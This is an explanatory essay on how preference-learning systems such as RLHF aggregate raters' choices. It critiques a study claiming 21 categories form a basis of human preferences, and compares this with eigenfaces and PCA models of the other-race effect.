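# Whose values a preference-learning system serves: common bases of preference and the precedents of personality factors and eigenfaces

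## How ratings train a model and what a common basis is

Preference learning uses people's ratings or choices to fit a model of what they want. AI companies use it to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude because almost anyone can say which of two replies they like better, even though nobody can write down a rule for what makes an explanation clear or a reply kind. A rater is a person whose judgments of a model's outputs are used to train or test it.

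Raters often disagree because they want different things. One may want a short answer and another a thorough one. Some researchers hold that a few dimensions shared by everyone can describe most of this disagreement, much as a handful of traits can describe a personality. These dimensions form a common basis, and a short list of numbers, called weights, gives each person's position on them. If these researchers are right, a developer can learn a new person's preferences from a few answers. But some people will want things that the dimensions leave out if the theory holds only on average.

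### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes its classic form, which OpenAI established in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The developers start with a language model that can only continue a text. They train it on roughly 10,000 examples of questions with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of adding more questions. Next, the model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater marks the better one. The developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score meant to predict how well people will like it. InstructGPT's reward model drew on 33,000 prompts. Finally, the language model answers a set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores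 the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters don't need to see the answers in this last step, and they influence it only through the scores.

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, explain that raters compare answers instead of writing ideal ones for a practical reason. Writing ideal answers at scale is too expensive and too demanding, and people are better at choosing than at composing. Raters often mark their choice on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the mark to a win for one answer before they train the reward model, which discards how strongly the rater felt. The winning answer may also be poor, since it only had to be better than the other one.

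According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such data are judgments that people make under instructions and time pressure and within a culture, and "two reasonable annotators may disagree". They therefore differ from the answer key of a mathematics test.

RLHF is now one of several stages of training. Companies also train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics, and often use another AI model instead of people to compare responses. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more and one AI preference less than a cent, though the leading companies still treat human data as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, and AI labels are the reverse. Using an AI judge may therefore remove much of the disagreement from the data without reducing disagreement among the public.

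### One score for everyone

To get from choices to scores, developers need a formula that links the two. The most common is the one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r(A)-r(B)))}$$

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer changes no prediction, and a score of 4 has meaning only relative to other scores. To fit the reward model, developers adjust r to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice, r is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number.

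Suppose that 100 people compare two answers, and that 70 choose A and 30 choose B. The formula reproduces this split by scoring A about 0.85 points above B. It would give the same lead if all 100 people had the same preference but chose inconsistently, each picking A seven times in ten. A would then be the best guess for everyone, whereas in a divided crowd 30 people prefer B and will continue to prefer it. With a single r for everyone, the fitted scores are the same in both cases, so the model treats disagreement between people as noise around one common taste.

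Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, object that the standard method treats all comparisons as if they came from the same reward function. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *LoRe*. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) had already surveyed 95 papers in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* and concluded that it was unclear how to collect and use feedback without bias, especially on highly subjective preferences and values.

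The last training step can move the chatbot further from the divided preferences of its raters. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. In the usual mathematical form of this trade-off, the ideal result multiplies the starting odds of A over B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the model at first gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, a lead of 0.85 becomes odds of almost 5,000 to 1. Real training runs only approximate this ideal, but a 70–30 split among people can end as near-unanimity in what the chatbot writes.

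Dropping the reward model does not help either. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the language model directly on the comparisons. In Sun and van der Schaar's derivation, it starts from the same Bradley–Terry formula with the same single r. Fitting one score to many people combines their preferences, whether or not the developers think of it that way, and theorists have shown that under certain conditions it ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a known voting rule.

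### A table of raters and its principal components

A common basis lets a system distinguish between people's preferences without building a separate model for each person. In the table, four invented raters score four answers to the same question from 1 to 10. Two answers are short and two are long, and one of each length contains jokes.

| | Short, with jokes | Short, plain | Long, with jokes | Long, plain |
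|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Cleo | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Dan | 4 | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which such a table varies most. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) describe it in *Principal component analysis* as creating new, uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

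The first step is to subtract each column's average. Ada's row becomes 4, 2, −2, −4 and Ben's becomes 0, 2, −2, 0. The averages contain what the raters have in common, and each row now shows only how that person's ratings differ from the averages.

Next comes the search for the direction along which the rows spread out most. In this table it runs from long to short: it counts both short answers as plus and both long ones as minus. At right angles to it lies a direction that sets jokes against plain prose, along which the raters differ less. (A computer finds these directions as the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of columns rises and falls together. The eigenvalue that goes with each direction is the variance along it.)

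The analyst then keeps the first few directions and drops the rest. Suppose the analyst keeps only the direction of length. Each person's weight is their position along it: 6 for Ada, 2 for Ben, −2 for Cleo and −6 for Dan. This weight now represents the person's whole row of four numbers.

The squared departures from the average add up to 96 over the whole table, and the direction of length accounts for 80 of that total. Explained variance is the share of a data set's total variation that the chosen basis reproduces, which here is 80/96, or 83%. Multiplying the direction by a person's weight and adding the averages back approximates that person's ratings. For Ada this gives 9, 8, 3, 2 in place of 10, 7, 4, 1. The reconstruction error is the difference between the original data and what the basis can reproduce. For the whole table it is 16 in squared points, and PCA guarantees that no other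 single direction would make it smaller.

The surviving direction accounts for 83 per cent of the variation in the ratings. That is enough for Ada and Dan, because their rebuilt ratings rank all four answers in the order they chose. Ben's rebuilt ratings are 7, 6, 5 and 4, so he appears to prefer jokes, although his real ratings favour the plain version both times. The surviving direction carries no information about jokes, so the reconstruction uses the average, and on average these raters like jokes. Cleo's rebuilt ratings have the same problem. The error in points is the same for all four people, but it is a tenth of Ada's departure from the average and half of Ben's.

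Explained variance describes the whole table, so it can be high even when the basis poorly represents someone whose tastes lie mostly in the dropped directions. It also depends on who is in the table. Jolliffe and Cadima note that the data set at hand defines the new variables, which are not fixed in advance. Raters from another country, or more people like Ben, could yield other directions. Theorists measure the disadvantage to a group by its reconstruction regret, which is the group's extra error under the common basis compared with the best basis of the same size for that group alone.

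### Summaries and causes

Psychologists more often use factor analysis, which looks similar but rests on a different idea. It explains the correlations between measured items, such as answers to a questionnaire, by a few unmeasured variables called factors. In the equation x = Λf + ε, the items x come from the factors f through a table of loadings Λ, which record how strongly each item relates to each factor, and ε is whatever is peculiar to each item. *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* (Fischer and Karl, 2019) gives the example of depression, which psychologists can't observe directly and infer from trouble sleeping, mood changes or weight gain.

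A principal component is only a weighted sum of the columns, so PCA makes no such inference. The direction of length in the table above summarizes what four people did. A factor analyst would also claim that people have a taste for brevity that produces their ratings, and that claim could be false. The two methods often give similar results. According to *On Common Factor and Principal Component Representations of Data*, some experts consider the differences small in practice, although the two rationales are very different. High explained variance alone doesn't show that human preferences have only a few dimensions, because a few components can also summarize the ratings well when the questions were few or similar.

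### From ratings to shared rewards

Real preference data are messier than a full table of scores. Each rater sees a tiny fraction of the answers and reports only which of two is better, and the language model keeps producing answers that nobody has rated. Researchers therefore replace the columns of the table with a function that can score any answer:

$$r_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

Here x is a prompt and y an answer. The function φ is the same for everyone and returns a short list of scores, one for each dimension of the basis. The list w_u holds person u's weights. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. If φ gives an answer 3 for brevity and 1 for humour, a person with weights 2 and −1 values it at 5. Each person's choices then follow the Bradley–Terry formula with r_u in place of r. This differs from standard practice only slightly in notation, since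 Sun and van der Schaar write a linear version of the ordinary reward model as r = w · φ(x,y), without the subscript u.

Shenfeld and colleagues fit φ and the weights together. They arrange the data as a table of users by pairs of answers, with a 1 or a 0 for each choice, and apply singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, to get a rough first estimate. Then they adjust φ and the weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For a new person, they keep φ fixed and fit only the weights, and they report that ten to twenty questions are enough. The program selects each question to remove the most uncertainty about that person's weights.

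The solution is not unique, because one can mix the dimensions of φ and adjust everybody's weights to compensate without changing the predictions. Calling a learned dimension "humour" is therefore an interpretation that needs its own evidence.

Bose and colleagues use the same product of shared scores and personal weights, but require each person's weights to be nonnegative and sum to one. Ada and Dan, who have opposite preferences about length, could not then be represented by weights of opposite sign on one dimension. The basis would need one reward for short answers and another for long ones, and each person would get a mixture of the two.

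### Being expressed and being counted

Knowing how well a basis can express what a person wants tells us very little about how much that person's wants will count. With both directions kept, length and jokes, the basis reproduces all four raters' ratings exactly. But if the company must choose one style for everyone, the versions with jokes win by average score, 6 to 5, while a vote ends in a tie, two against two. The average favours Ada and Dan because they rate the versions three points apart, while Ben and Cleo rate them one point apart. Averaging and voting are different aggregation rules, which turn many people's preferences into one decision, and the company has to choose between them separately because a basis doesn't include such a rule.

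Personal weights remove part of the problem, because if everyone gets their own rewards, nobody has to merge conflicting opinions into one. Bose and colleagues present this as a merit of the approach. It holds as long as each answer affects only the person who asked for it. A default setting, a refusal policy or a text that many people will read still needs one decision for everyone.

Even fitting φ involves a choice about how much each person counts. Bose and colleagues average the errors within each person before adding up the averages, so someone who made ten comparisons matters as much as someone who made a hundred. Shenfeld and colleagues add up the errors over all comparisons, so people who made more comparisons have more influence on the shared dimensions. Neither paper is about fairness between raters, but choosing either formula means taking a position on it.

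The hope that a small basis will be enough rests on older successes in two fields, which Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) cite in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*. In face recognition, a small set of "eigenfaces", the principal components of a collection of face images, captures most of the physical variation between faces. In psychology, the Big Five and other schemes describe people by a few traits. Vodrahalli and colleagues report a similar result for preferences, which they reduce to 21 categories. The two precedents only show that a small basis can describe how people differ, since a face-recognition system never has to choose one face for everybody.

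## A study that reduces human preferences to 21 categories

In a study published in March 2025, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou report that 21 categories capture more than 89% of "preference variation across individuals" and describe the set as analogous to a canonical basis. Besides eigenfaces and the Big Five, they cite two other personality schemes as precedents: the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into 16 types, and the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire that psychologists use to assess mental disorders. These precedents all describe individual faces or people, but the 21 categories describe votes, and the reported analysis never links the votes that one person cast.

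### From votes to categories

The votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, collected 33,000 of these conversations from more than 13,000 users between April and June 2023 and made them public that year in *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release*. Vodrahalli and colleagues kept only the English conversations that had a single question and did not end in a tie, which left 18,319.

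For each conversation, Vodrahalli and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the question and both answers, told it which answer the user had chosen, and asked for the most likely "stylistic" reasons for the choice. The users had not given reasons themselves. GPT-4o produced 4,469 different phrases, such as "Simplified Explanation" and "Humor and Wit". The researchers used further prompts to merge phrases with similar meanings into 230 categories, so that "brevity" became "concise" and "adherence to user request" became "follows instructions". They then dropped every category that appeared in less than 1% of the conversations, which left 21.

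These are the six most frequent:

| Category | Share of conversations | Distinct phrases in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 48.2% | 474 |
| Thoroughness | 39.2% | 414 |
| Accuracy | 28.5% | 248 |
| Concise | 15.3% | 28 |
| Relevance | 15.1% | 202 |
| Engagement | 11.2% | 237 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because most conversations have two categories. They drop quickly after the engagement category, to 5.2% for innovation, 1.4% for humour and 1.1% for efficiency, which is last on the list.

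### Checking GPT-4o's guesses

To see whether the reasons were plausible, Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 English-speaking residents of the United States and gave each of them 20 tasks. In each task, the raters saw a question with two answers and were told that most people preferred the first. They ticked the reasons they thought explained this preference. One option was GPT-4o's reason for that conversation, others were reasons from elsewhere in the data, and the last was "other reason(s)". The raters picked GPT-4o's reason over 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" 8.35% of the time. Three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude 3.7) picked GPT-4o's reason over 90% of the time.

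This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o doesn't invent absurd reasons, but the test was easy. In the survey's sample task, the question is a request for three concise statements true of both cars and computers. The wrong options include a "peaceful tone" and a concise explanation of a sonnet's theme, which anyone could rule out without thinking about preferences.

The raters also explained other people's choices instead of making their own. The survey's claim that "most people" preferred an answer was made up, since a single user had cast each vote. If that user liked an answer because it agreed with their politics, or because the other one had annoyed them, the test would not detect this if clarity seemed like a good explanation to an outsider.

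### What the 89% measures

The 89% is the share of GPT-4o's distinct phrases that fall under the 21 surviving categories. (The category sizes in the paper's appendix add up to 2,752 of the 4,469 phrases, or 62%, so the 89% may count something slightly different.) A count of distinct phrases depends on how many ways GPT-4o words an idea. For example, the category "Diversity", which covers variety in the options or perspectives an answer offers, has 160 phrases and "Concise" has 28, yet "Diversity" appears in only a fifth as many conversations.

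Neither kind of count can measure how much people differ. Imagine two crowds of 100 users who each vote ten times. In the first, everyone votes for clarity five times and for brevity five times, depending on the question, so the users don't differ from each other at all. In the second, 50 users always vote for clarity and the other 50 always vote for brevity, so they form two opposed camps. For both crowds, GPT-4o would write clarity as the reason 500 times and brevity 500 times, and two categories would cover all the reasons.

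The most frequent categories may be the least informative about individuals, because nearly everybody wants an answer to be clear, accurate and relevant. Vodrahalli and colleagues recognise this when they describe a word cloud of all the reasons as "the mean preferences of a generic person". PCA would remove that mean first, so a quality that everyone values equally would contribute nothing, however often it decided a vote. The variation the study documents is between topics. Humour, for example, matters more often in conversations about the arts than elsewhere. The same person can want different things from an answer about a poem and an answer about a spreadsheet.

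The 1% cut, equal to 183 conversations, matters more for fairness. Suppose one user in 200 relies on a screen reader that garbles tables, and always votes for the answer without them. If these users vote as often as everyone else, their reason will appear in about 0.5% of the conversations, and the cut will remove it. The cut therefore excludes rare preferences, even when they decide every vote a person casts. It also sets the number of categories at 21. The shares decline gradually towards the threshold, with no gap to mark a natural stopping point, and a threshold of 2% would have left 13 categories.

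The categories are labels that GPT-4o attached to votes after it was given the result. They don't form a basis in the sense of PCA, because they have no loadings from which an analyst could rebuild a person's ratings, and the study has no formula that predicts a vote from a person's labels. The labels also aren't at right angles to each other. "Concise" and "Thoroughness" look like opposite ends of one dimension, and "Informative" overlaps with "Thoroughness".

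Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that future work could model each user as a linear or non-linear combination of the categories. Each person would then have weights on the categories, as people do on the dimensions that Shenfeld and colleagues and Bose and colleagues learn from identified users. Until someone does this with the 21 categories, the study's data do not support the claim about variation across individuals.

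### Comparing and training models with the categories

The analogy may be meant loosely, with the categories serving as a short vocabulary for talking about preferences, in the way that people use "extravert" without a factor analysis in mind. The categories are useful as a vocabulary, and the study gives two demonstrations of this.

Vodrahalli and colleagues ranked the models by Elo rating, a system from chess in which a player's score rises with each win and falls with each loss, first using all the votes and then using the votes in each category separately. GPT-4 came first overall and first for humour, but third for conciseness, behind GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca 13B, a small early model. A single leaderboard would hide such differences. The category rankings need careful interpretation, though, because a vote counts towards conciseness only if GPT-4o explained the win by conciseness, so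 the shorter answer has already won in most of these votes. Alpaca's second place probably shows that it writes short answers, not that people who like short answers would choose it.

The rankings also mislabel two models. They list Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, a year after the users voted. LMSYS names Claude-v1 among the models in the data, so the labels must refer to older versions.

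In the other demonstration, Vodrahalli and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen2 7B and Ministral 8B, on the votes in one category at a time. They held back half of each category's votes for testing and had a language model score the new answers against three desired and three undesired criteria. They report a significant improvement for about 40% of the categories. Training on "Concise" had the most visible effect, making answers about 60% shorter. The detailed results are a little weaker. They list 17 significant changes among the 42 combinations of model and category, and three of the 17 are declines. For example, Ministral scored lower on clarity, the most frequent category, after training on the votes for clarity. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that the training method works better for style than for accuracy, and that some categories had too few examples.

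### Features that can win or lose votes

A category's frequency doesn't show whether voters usually reward it. To measure this, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had a language model mark which of two answers showed a trait more strongly, and compared the marks with the human votes. Their score runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if voters choose the answer with the trait more often than chance, and larger when the trait distinguishes many of the pairs. On general Chatbot Arena data, "more verbose" scored 0.16 and "more concise" scored −0.09.

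Concise answers tended to lose, even though "Concise" is the fourth most frequent of the 21 categories. Both can be true because GPT-4o explained only why the winning answer was preferred. If a short answer lost, GPT-4o could describe the winner as thorough, and the loss would not lower the count for "Concise".

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested a similar question more strictly. They removed questions with objectively correct answers from seven data sets. For each data set, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rewrites a long list of numbers as a few active features, on the differences between the two answers in each pair. A language model then described the features in words, such as "uses emojis". None of these steps used the votes, so the features could turn out to be irrelevant to them.

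Each data set had 32 of these features, with about four active in a typical pair. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features predicted the votes with an average score of 0.672, against 0.766 for a full reward model, which is about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. Movva and colleagues also compared the features with reasons that some annotators had written for their choices. At least one active feature matched the written reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. These results give some support to the more modest half of Vodrahalli and colleagues' claim, that a short list can describe what decides most votes.

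They also show what a list of 21 categories can miss. In newer Chatbot Arena data, the strongest preference was against refusals, which had a win rate 31 percentage points lower. None of the 21 categories mentions refusals. This may be because the two studies used votes from different periods, but the word "stylistic" in GPT-4o's prompt may also have led it to leave out such reasons. Other preferences reversed between data sets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, an early collection of ratings from Anthropic. Categories based on one website's voters may therefore describe other people badly.

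One of the seven data sets, Community Alignment, identifies its annotators, so the researchers could examine who disagreed with whom. The largest disagreement by far was about layout. Writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's win rate by 48 points overall, yet an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. A table of frequent reasons would show that lists are popular but would not show this minority. When the researchers gave each annotator a personal weight for this feature, their predictions improved slightly, by up to 1.1 points on the same scale (expressed as a percentage) after 16 conversations.

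### From named reasons to personal weights

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) turn reasons guessed by a language model into a real basis. They begin much as Vodrahalli and colleagues do, but they ask the model for reasons to choose either option, without telling it what anyone chose. The model condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions. The researchers then score the options on each dimension and fit a vector to the scores. The vector is a direction in the space of numbers that represents the texts, which allows a comparison with PCA.

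For chatbot answers, fifteen dimensions, including conciseness, structure and emotional resonance, covered only 6% of the variance, which is 14% of what the best 15 directions would have covered. For moral dilemmas, ten dimensions covered 15% of the variance, or 58% of the optimum. These figures describe differences between the options, not between people. A low figure isn't necessarily a bad sign, since texts differ in many ways that no reader cares about. Still, the results show that a list of sensible-sounding dimensions can be far from the directions along which the answers vary.

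The experiments with people were more encouraging. Wojtowicz and colleagues had 450 people judge moral dilemmas and 449 choose between films. Each person made 20 choices, which the researchers used to fit personal weights on the ten dimensions. Among the roughly 150 people in each experiment who gave no further feedback, these weights predicted choices left out of the fitting better than weights on ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. They also did at least as well as weights on the ten best PCA directions. A basis of guessed reasons can therefore help predict what an individual will choose. The researchers didn't run this experiment on chatbot answers, so it's unclear whether the 21 categories would do the same.

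### What a test on people would need

Researchers would need to know who cast each vote to support the strong claim, that a few dimensions describe how people differ in what they want from a chatbot. The Chatbot Arena data include an anonymised user ID in every record. But the data contain 33,000 conversations from 13,000 users, an average of about 2.5 per user, and the users typed their own questions, so two people rarely judged the same pair of answers. Even with the IDs, researchers could learn little about most users.

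A better data set would have many people judge the same answers, as Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan did in the invented table. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a way to count the dimensions of disagreement in such a table:

$$d_R = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal direction. If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the result is k. For those four raters, length accounted for 80 points of squared variation and jokes for 16, which gives 96²/(80² + 16²), or about 1.4 dimensions. The result can never exceed the number of raters, so a small panel can make preferences look simpler than they are. A panel of three will show at most three dimensions of disagreement even if the public has thirty.

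The answers must also differ in ways that people might care about. If both answers to every question take the same moral view, the votes can't show who disagrees with it. Movva and colleagues compared two data sets whose annotators had all been told to start conversations about values. In PRISM, the answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. In Community Alignment, a single model was told to write answers with diverse values, and the answers differed in content.

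Finally, the dimensions have to work for people who played no part in finding them. Higashi (2026) tested this in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, using ten public data sets with about 20,000 raters. The method learns shared dimensions from some of the raters, estimates a new person's position on them from a few judgments, often 20, and predicts that person's remaining judgments. Higashi compared four versions of the model, from most to least restrictive. The first gives everyone the same taste. The second lets people differ in how much they care about each dimension, but not prefer the opposite direction from the majority. The third allows opposite preferences, and the fourth adds personal tastes for particular items that no shared dimension can express.

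In a set of attractiveness ratings for faces, 20 judgments from a new person raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings from 0.590 to 0.622 when the model let people differ only in emphasis. The more flexible versions added almost nothing. For artworks, predictions improved further when the model also let people have opposite preferences on the same dimension. Between abstract and figurative art, 28% of the raters had the opposite preference from the population as a whole. Higashi tried the version with tastes for particular items only on faces, so the results for art don't establish that shared dimensions are enough to account for people's preferences in art.

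None of the ten data sets contains chatbot answers, but the method does not exclude them. The result for art also depended on who rated the works. When a different sample judged the same works, the group on the opposite side was much smaller. Developers who ran the test on one sample of chatbot users would have to repeat it on others before calling the dimensions a basis of human preferences.

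## Experiments with face images

Researchers have built a basis of eigenfaces mostly from the faces of one group and then tested it on another. The study of the 21 preference categories did not attempt a comparable test. The first eigenfaces came from a narrow sample, which was already a reason to run one.

### A basis from 115 students

Sirovich and Kirby (1987), in *Low-dimensional procedure for the characterization of human faces*, wanted to describe a face with as few numbers as possible. A picture of 128 by 128 pixels takes 16,384 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The two mathematicians stopped students walking by at Brown University and photographed 115 people. They lined up the pictures so that the pupils and midline of every face fell in the same place, and adjusted the brightness so that the cheeks matched a standard level. Then they subtracted the average face and applied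 PCA as in the table of four raters, but with pixels in place of answers, so each component is also a ghostly picture.

Most of the work used pictures cropped to the eyes and nose. About 40 weights reproduced such a picture to within about 3%. Whole faces needed more components, and Sirovich and Kirby estimated that fewer than 100 would be enough for a likeness.

The 3% error is measured against the whole picture, including the average face that all the pictures share, so it understates how much of what distinguishes each face is lost. If a face differs from the average by 15% on this scale, a 3% error is a fifth of that difference. Nearly all the faces that Sirovich and Kirby tested had also been used to produce the basis. With 115 pictures, PCA finds at most 114 components, and all 114 together would reproduce every picture perfectly, even if the pictures showed random dots. A close fit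 to these faces is therefore weak evidence that the basis would fit other faces.

The students were mainly male undergraduates. Sirovich and Kirby sought "smooth-skinned caucasian males" because they wanted a uniform group for a first demonstration. They tried only three faces from outside the set, again cropped to the eyes and nose. With 40 components, the error was 7.8% for a face they had deliberately lit badly, and 3.9% and 2.4% for two women. They took the women's results as a sign that the cropped features hardly depend on gender, as long as nobody wears makeup. Two women are too few to establish that, and the cropping had removed the hair, mouth and jaw. In a later and much larger collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild, PCA reproduced women's faces less accurately than men's, which led theorists to propose a "fair PCA".

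### Recognising sixteen people

Turk and Pentland (1991) named the components "eigenfaces" in *Eigenfaces for Recognition* and used them to identify people. Turk (2013) recalls in *Over Twenty Years of Eigenfaces* that the problem came from Arbitron, a company that measured television audiences. Arbitron wanted a box that could recognise a family and their friends in the living room and ignore the dog on the couch.

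Turk and Pentland computed seven eigenfaces from pictures of 16 people and stored each person's seven weights. To identify the person in a new picture, their program calculated the picture's weights and looked for the person with the closest stored weights. They tested it on more than 2,500 pictures of the same 16 people, which varied in lighting, head orientation and head size. At first, the program had to name somebody for every picture. Then they let it answer "unknown" when no stored weights were close enough.

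| What changed between pictures | Correct when the program named every face | "Unknown" answers needed to avoid all errors | Correct when 20% of answers were "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 96% | 19% | 100% |
| Head orientation | 85% | 39% | 94% |
| Head size | 64% | 60% | 74% |

Guessing would have been right about 6% of the time, so the seven weights held a lot of information about who was in the picture. But recognizing a face is easier than reproducing it. Seven weights are enough to identify someone if they differ from those of the other fifteen people, even if the face rebuilt from them is a poor likeness. Similarly, a few weights might be enough to tell a chatbot's users apart without predicting very well what any of them wants.

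Turk and Pentland expected the approach to scale to more people, and cited Sirovich and Kirby's work as some evidence that a relatively small number of eigenfaces would be enough even for "a large segment of the population". But they also described the people in that work as Caucasian males, so it gives limited support for that broader claim.

### The distance from face space

A program can calculate eigenface weights for any picture, including one of the dog. By chance, the dog's weights might be close to those of a family member. Turk and Pentland's safeguard was to rebuild the picture from its weights and compare the result with the original:

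$$\varepsilon^2 = \lVert \Phi - \Phi_f \rVert^2$$

Here Φ is the new picture minus the average face, and Φ_f is the part of Φ that the eigenfaces can rebuild. Turk and Pentland call the set of all pictures that the eigenfaces can rebuild "face space". The new picture's distance from face space, ε, is the reconstruction error for that one picture. In their examples, the measure of this distance was 29.8 and 58.5 for two faces from the training set and 5,217.4 for a picture that was not a face.

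The program then measures how far the picture is from face space and how far its weights are from each known person's. If the picture is close to face space and its weights are close to a known person's, the program names that person. If the picture is close to face space but its weights match nobody's, the program classifies it as a stranger's face. If the picture is far from face space, the program rejects it as not a face, even when its weights match a known person's perfectly.

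The test needs only the picture, so a developer can use it to detect inputs that the basis doesn't fit, but it doesn't show why they don't fit. Turk and Pentland took a large distance to mean that the picture showed no face. A face of a kind that was rare in the training set would also have a larger distance, and a strict threshold could reject it. Their accuracy figures come from the same 16 people whose pictures were used to compute the eigenfaces, so the figures don't show how often this would happen.

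### A basis learned mostly from one race

O’Toole, Deffenbacher and colleagues (1991), in *Simulating the “other-race effect” as a problem in perceptual learning*, directly tested what happens to people who are rare in the sample. It is well known that people recognise faces of their own race more accurately than other faces. One explanation is that people learn to notice the features that distinguish the faces they see most often. This is hard to test on people because no experimenter can control whose faces someone sees over a lifetime, but it is easy to control which faces a computer learns from.

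The experiments used 319 pictures of young Caucasian and Japanese adults without beards or glasses, about half of them women. The model was an autoassociative memory, a simple neural network trained to reproduce its input. Analysing such a network into its eigenvectors is equivalent to PCA. One network learned 95 Caucasian and 5 Japanese faces, and another learned 95 Japanese and 5 Caucasian faces.

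O'Toole and colleagues measured how well a network reproduced a face by treating the original picture and its reconstruction as long lists of numbers and taking the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means that the two are identical apart from overall intensity. Each network reproduced the 100 faces it had learned almost perfectly, including the five from the minority race, with an average cosine of 0.98. With new faces, the networks reproduced the majority race better than the minority race.

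O'Toole and colleagues then rebuilt 50 new faces of each race and compared the reconstructions with one another. Faces of the minority race came out more alike than faces of the majority race, whether the reconstructions used few eigenvectors or many. Both results held whether the Japanese or the Caucasian faces were the minority, which rules out the simplest objection, that the Japanese pictures were more alike to begin with or harder to reproduce.

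The eigenvectors explain why. A network rebuilds a face f as a weighted sum:

$$\hat f = (f \cdot e_1)\,e_1 + (f \cdot e_2)\,e_2 + \dots + (f \cdot e_n)\,e_n$$

Each eigenvector e is a face-like picture, and its weight f · e measures how much of that picture the face f contains. The sum can't include anything that is missing from all the eigenvectors. The eigenvectors come from the training faces, and five minority faces can add at most five independent directions to them. Five people don't show all the ways in which members of their race differ, so a new minority face is more likely to have features that the network can't rebuild.

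The same formula explains why these faces come out alike. For two faces f and g, the difference between the reconstructions is the sum of ((f − g) · e)e over the eigenvectors e. If f and g differ only in a detail around the eyes that no eigenvector contains, every term is zero and the reconstructions are identical. Real faces lose only some of their differences, but minority faces lose more than majority faces do, and the network rebuilds what is left from eigenvectors that resemble the majority. With 95 Caucasian faces, for example, the first eigenvector had the rounder eyes and face typical of that group.

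The split of 95 and 5 was arbitrary and extreme. When O'Toole and colleagues repeated the reconstruction test with 75 and 25, the difference between the races was smaller but still there. Minorities of a quarter are common among raters, so the milder result may be more relevant.

The evidence on recognition is weaker. O'Toole and colleagues first tested whether the networks could distinguish the faces they had learned from new ones, counting a face as "seen" if its reconstruction was close enough to the original. They found no disadvantage for the minority. They suggested that five faces were too few, and that the first few eigenvectors already captured the large difference between the races. They then added a short-term memory of 40 Caucasian and 40 Japanese faces to the network with a Caucasian majority, giving the old experience a weight of 0.75 and the new faces 0.25. This model separated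 learned from new faces better for Caucasian faces than for Japanese ones. However, they chose the weights arbitrarily and had too few Japanese pictures to repeat the test with the races swapped.

### Later tests of the other-race effect

Haque and Cottrell (2005), in *Modeling the Other-race Advantage with PCA*, tested recognition after training on mostly Caucasian faces, mostly Asian faces, and a balanced control set. In each of 50 runs, they computed 20 components from 48 faces. The program then studied ten new faces of each race and had to pick them out from 20 others. After training on 44 Caucasian and 4 Asian faces, it wrongly recognised 42% of the Asian faces it had not studied and 21% of the Caucasian ones. Its score for telling studied from unstudied faces (d′, where zero means guessing) was 0.58 higher for Caucasian faces. When the majority was Asian, the score was 0.73 higher for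 Asian faces.

With 24 training faces of each race, the program wrongly recognised 30% of the unstudied Caucasian faces and 32% of the Asian ones, and the remaining difference in d′ was not statistically significant. Balancing the sample therefore removed most of the disadvantage. It also seems to have raised the error rate for Caucasian faces, from 21% to 30%, since the basis still had only 20 components.

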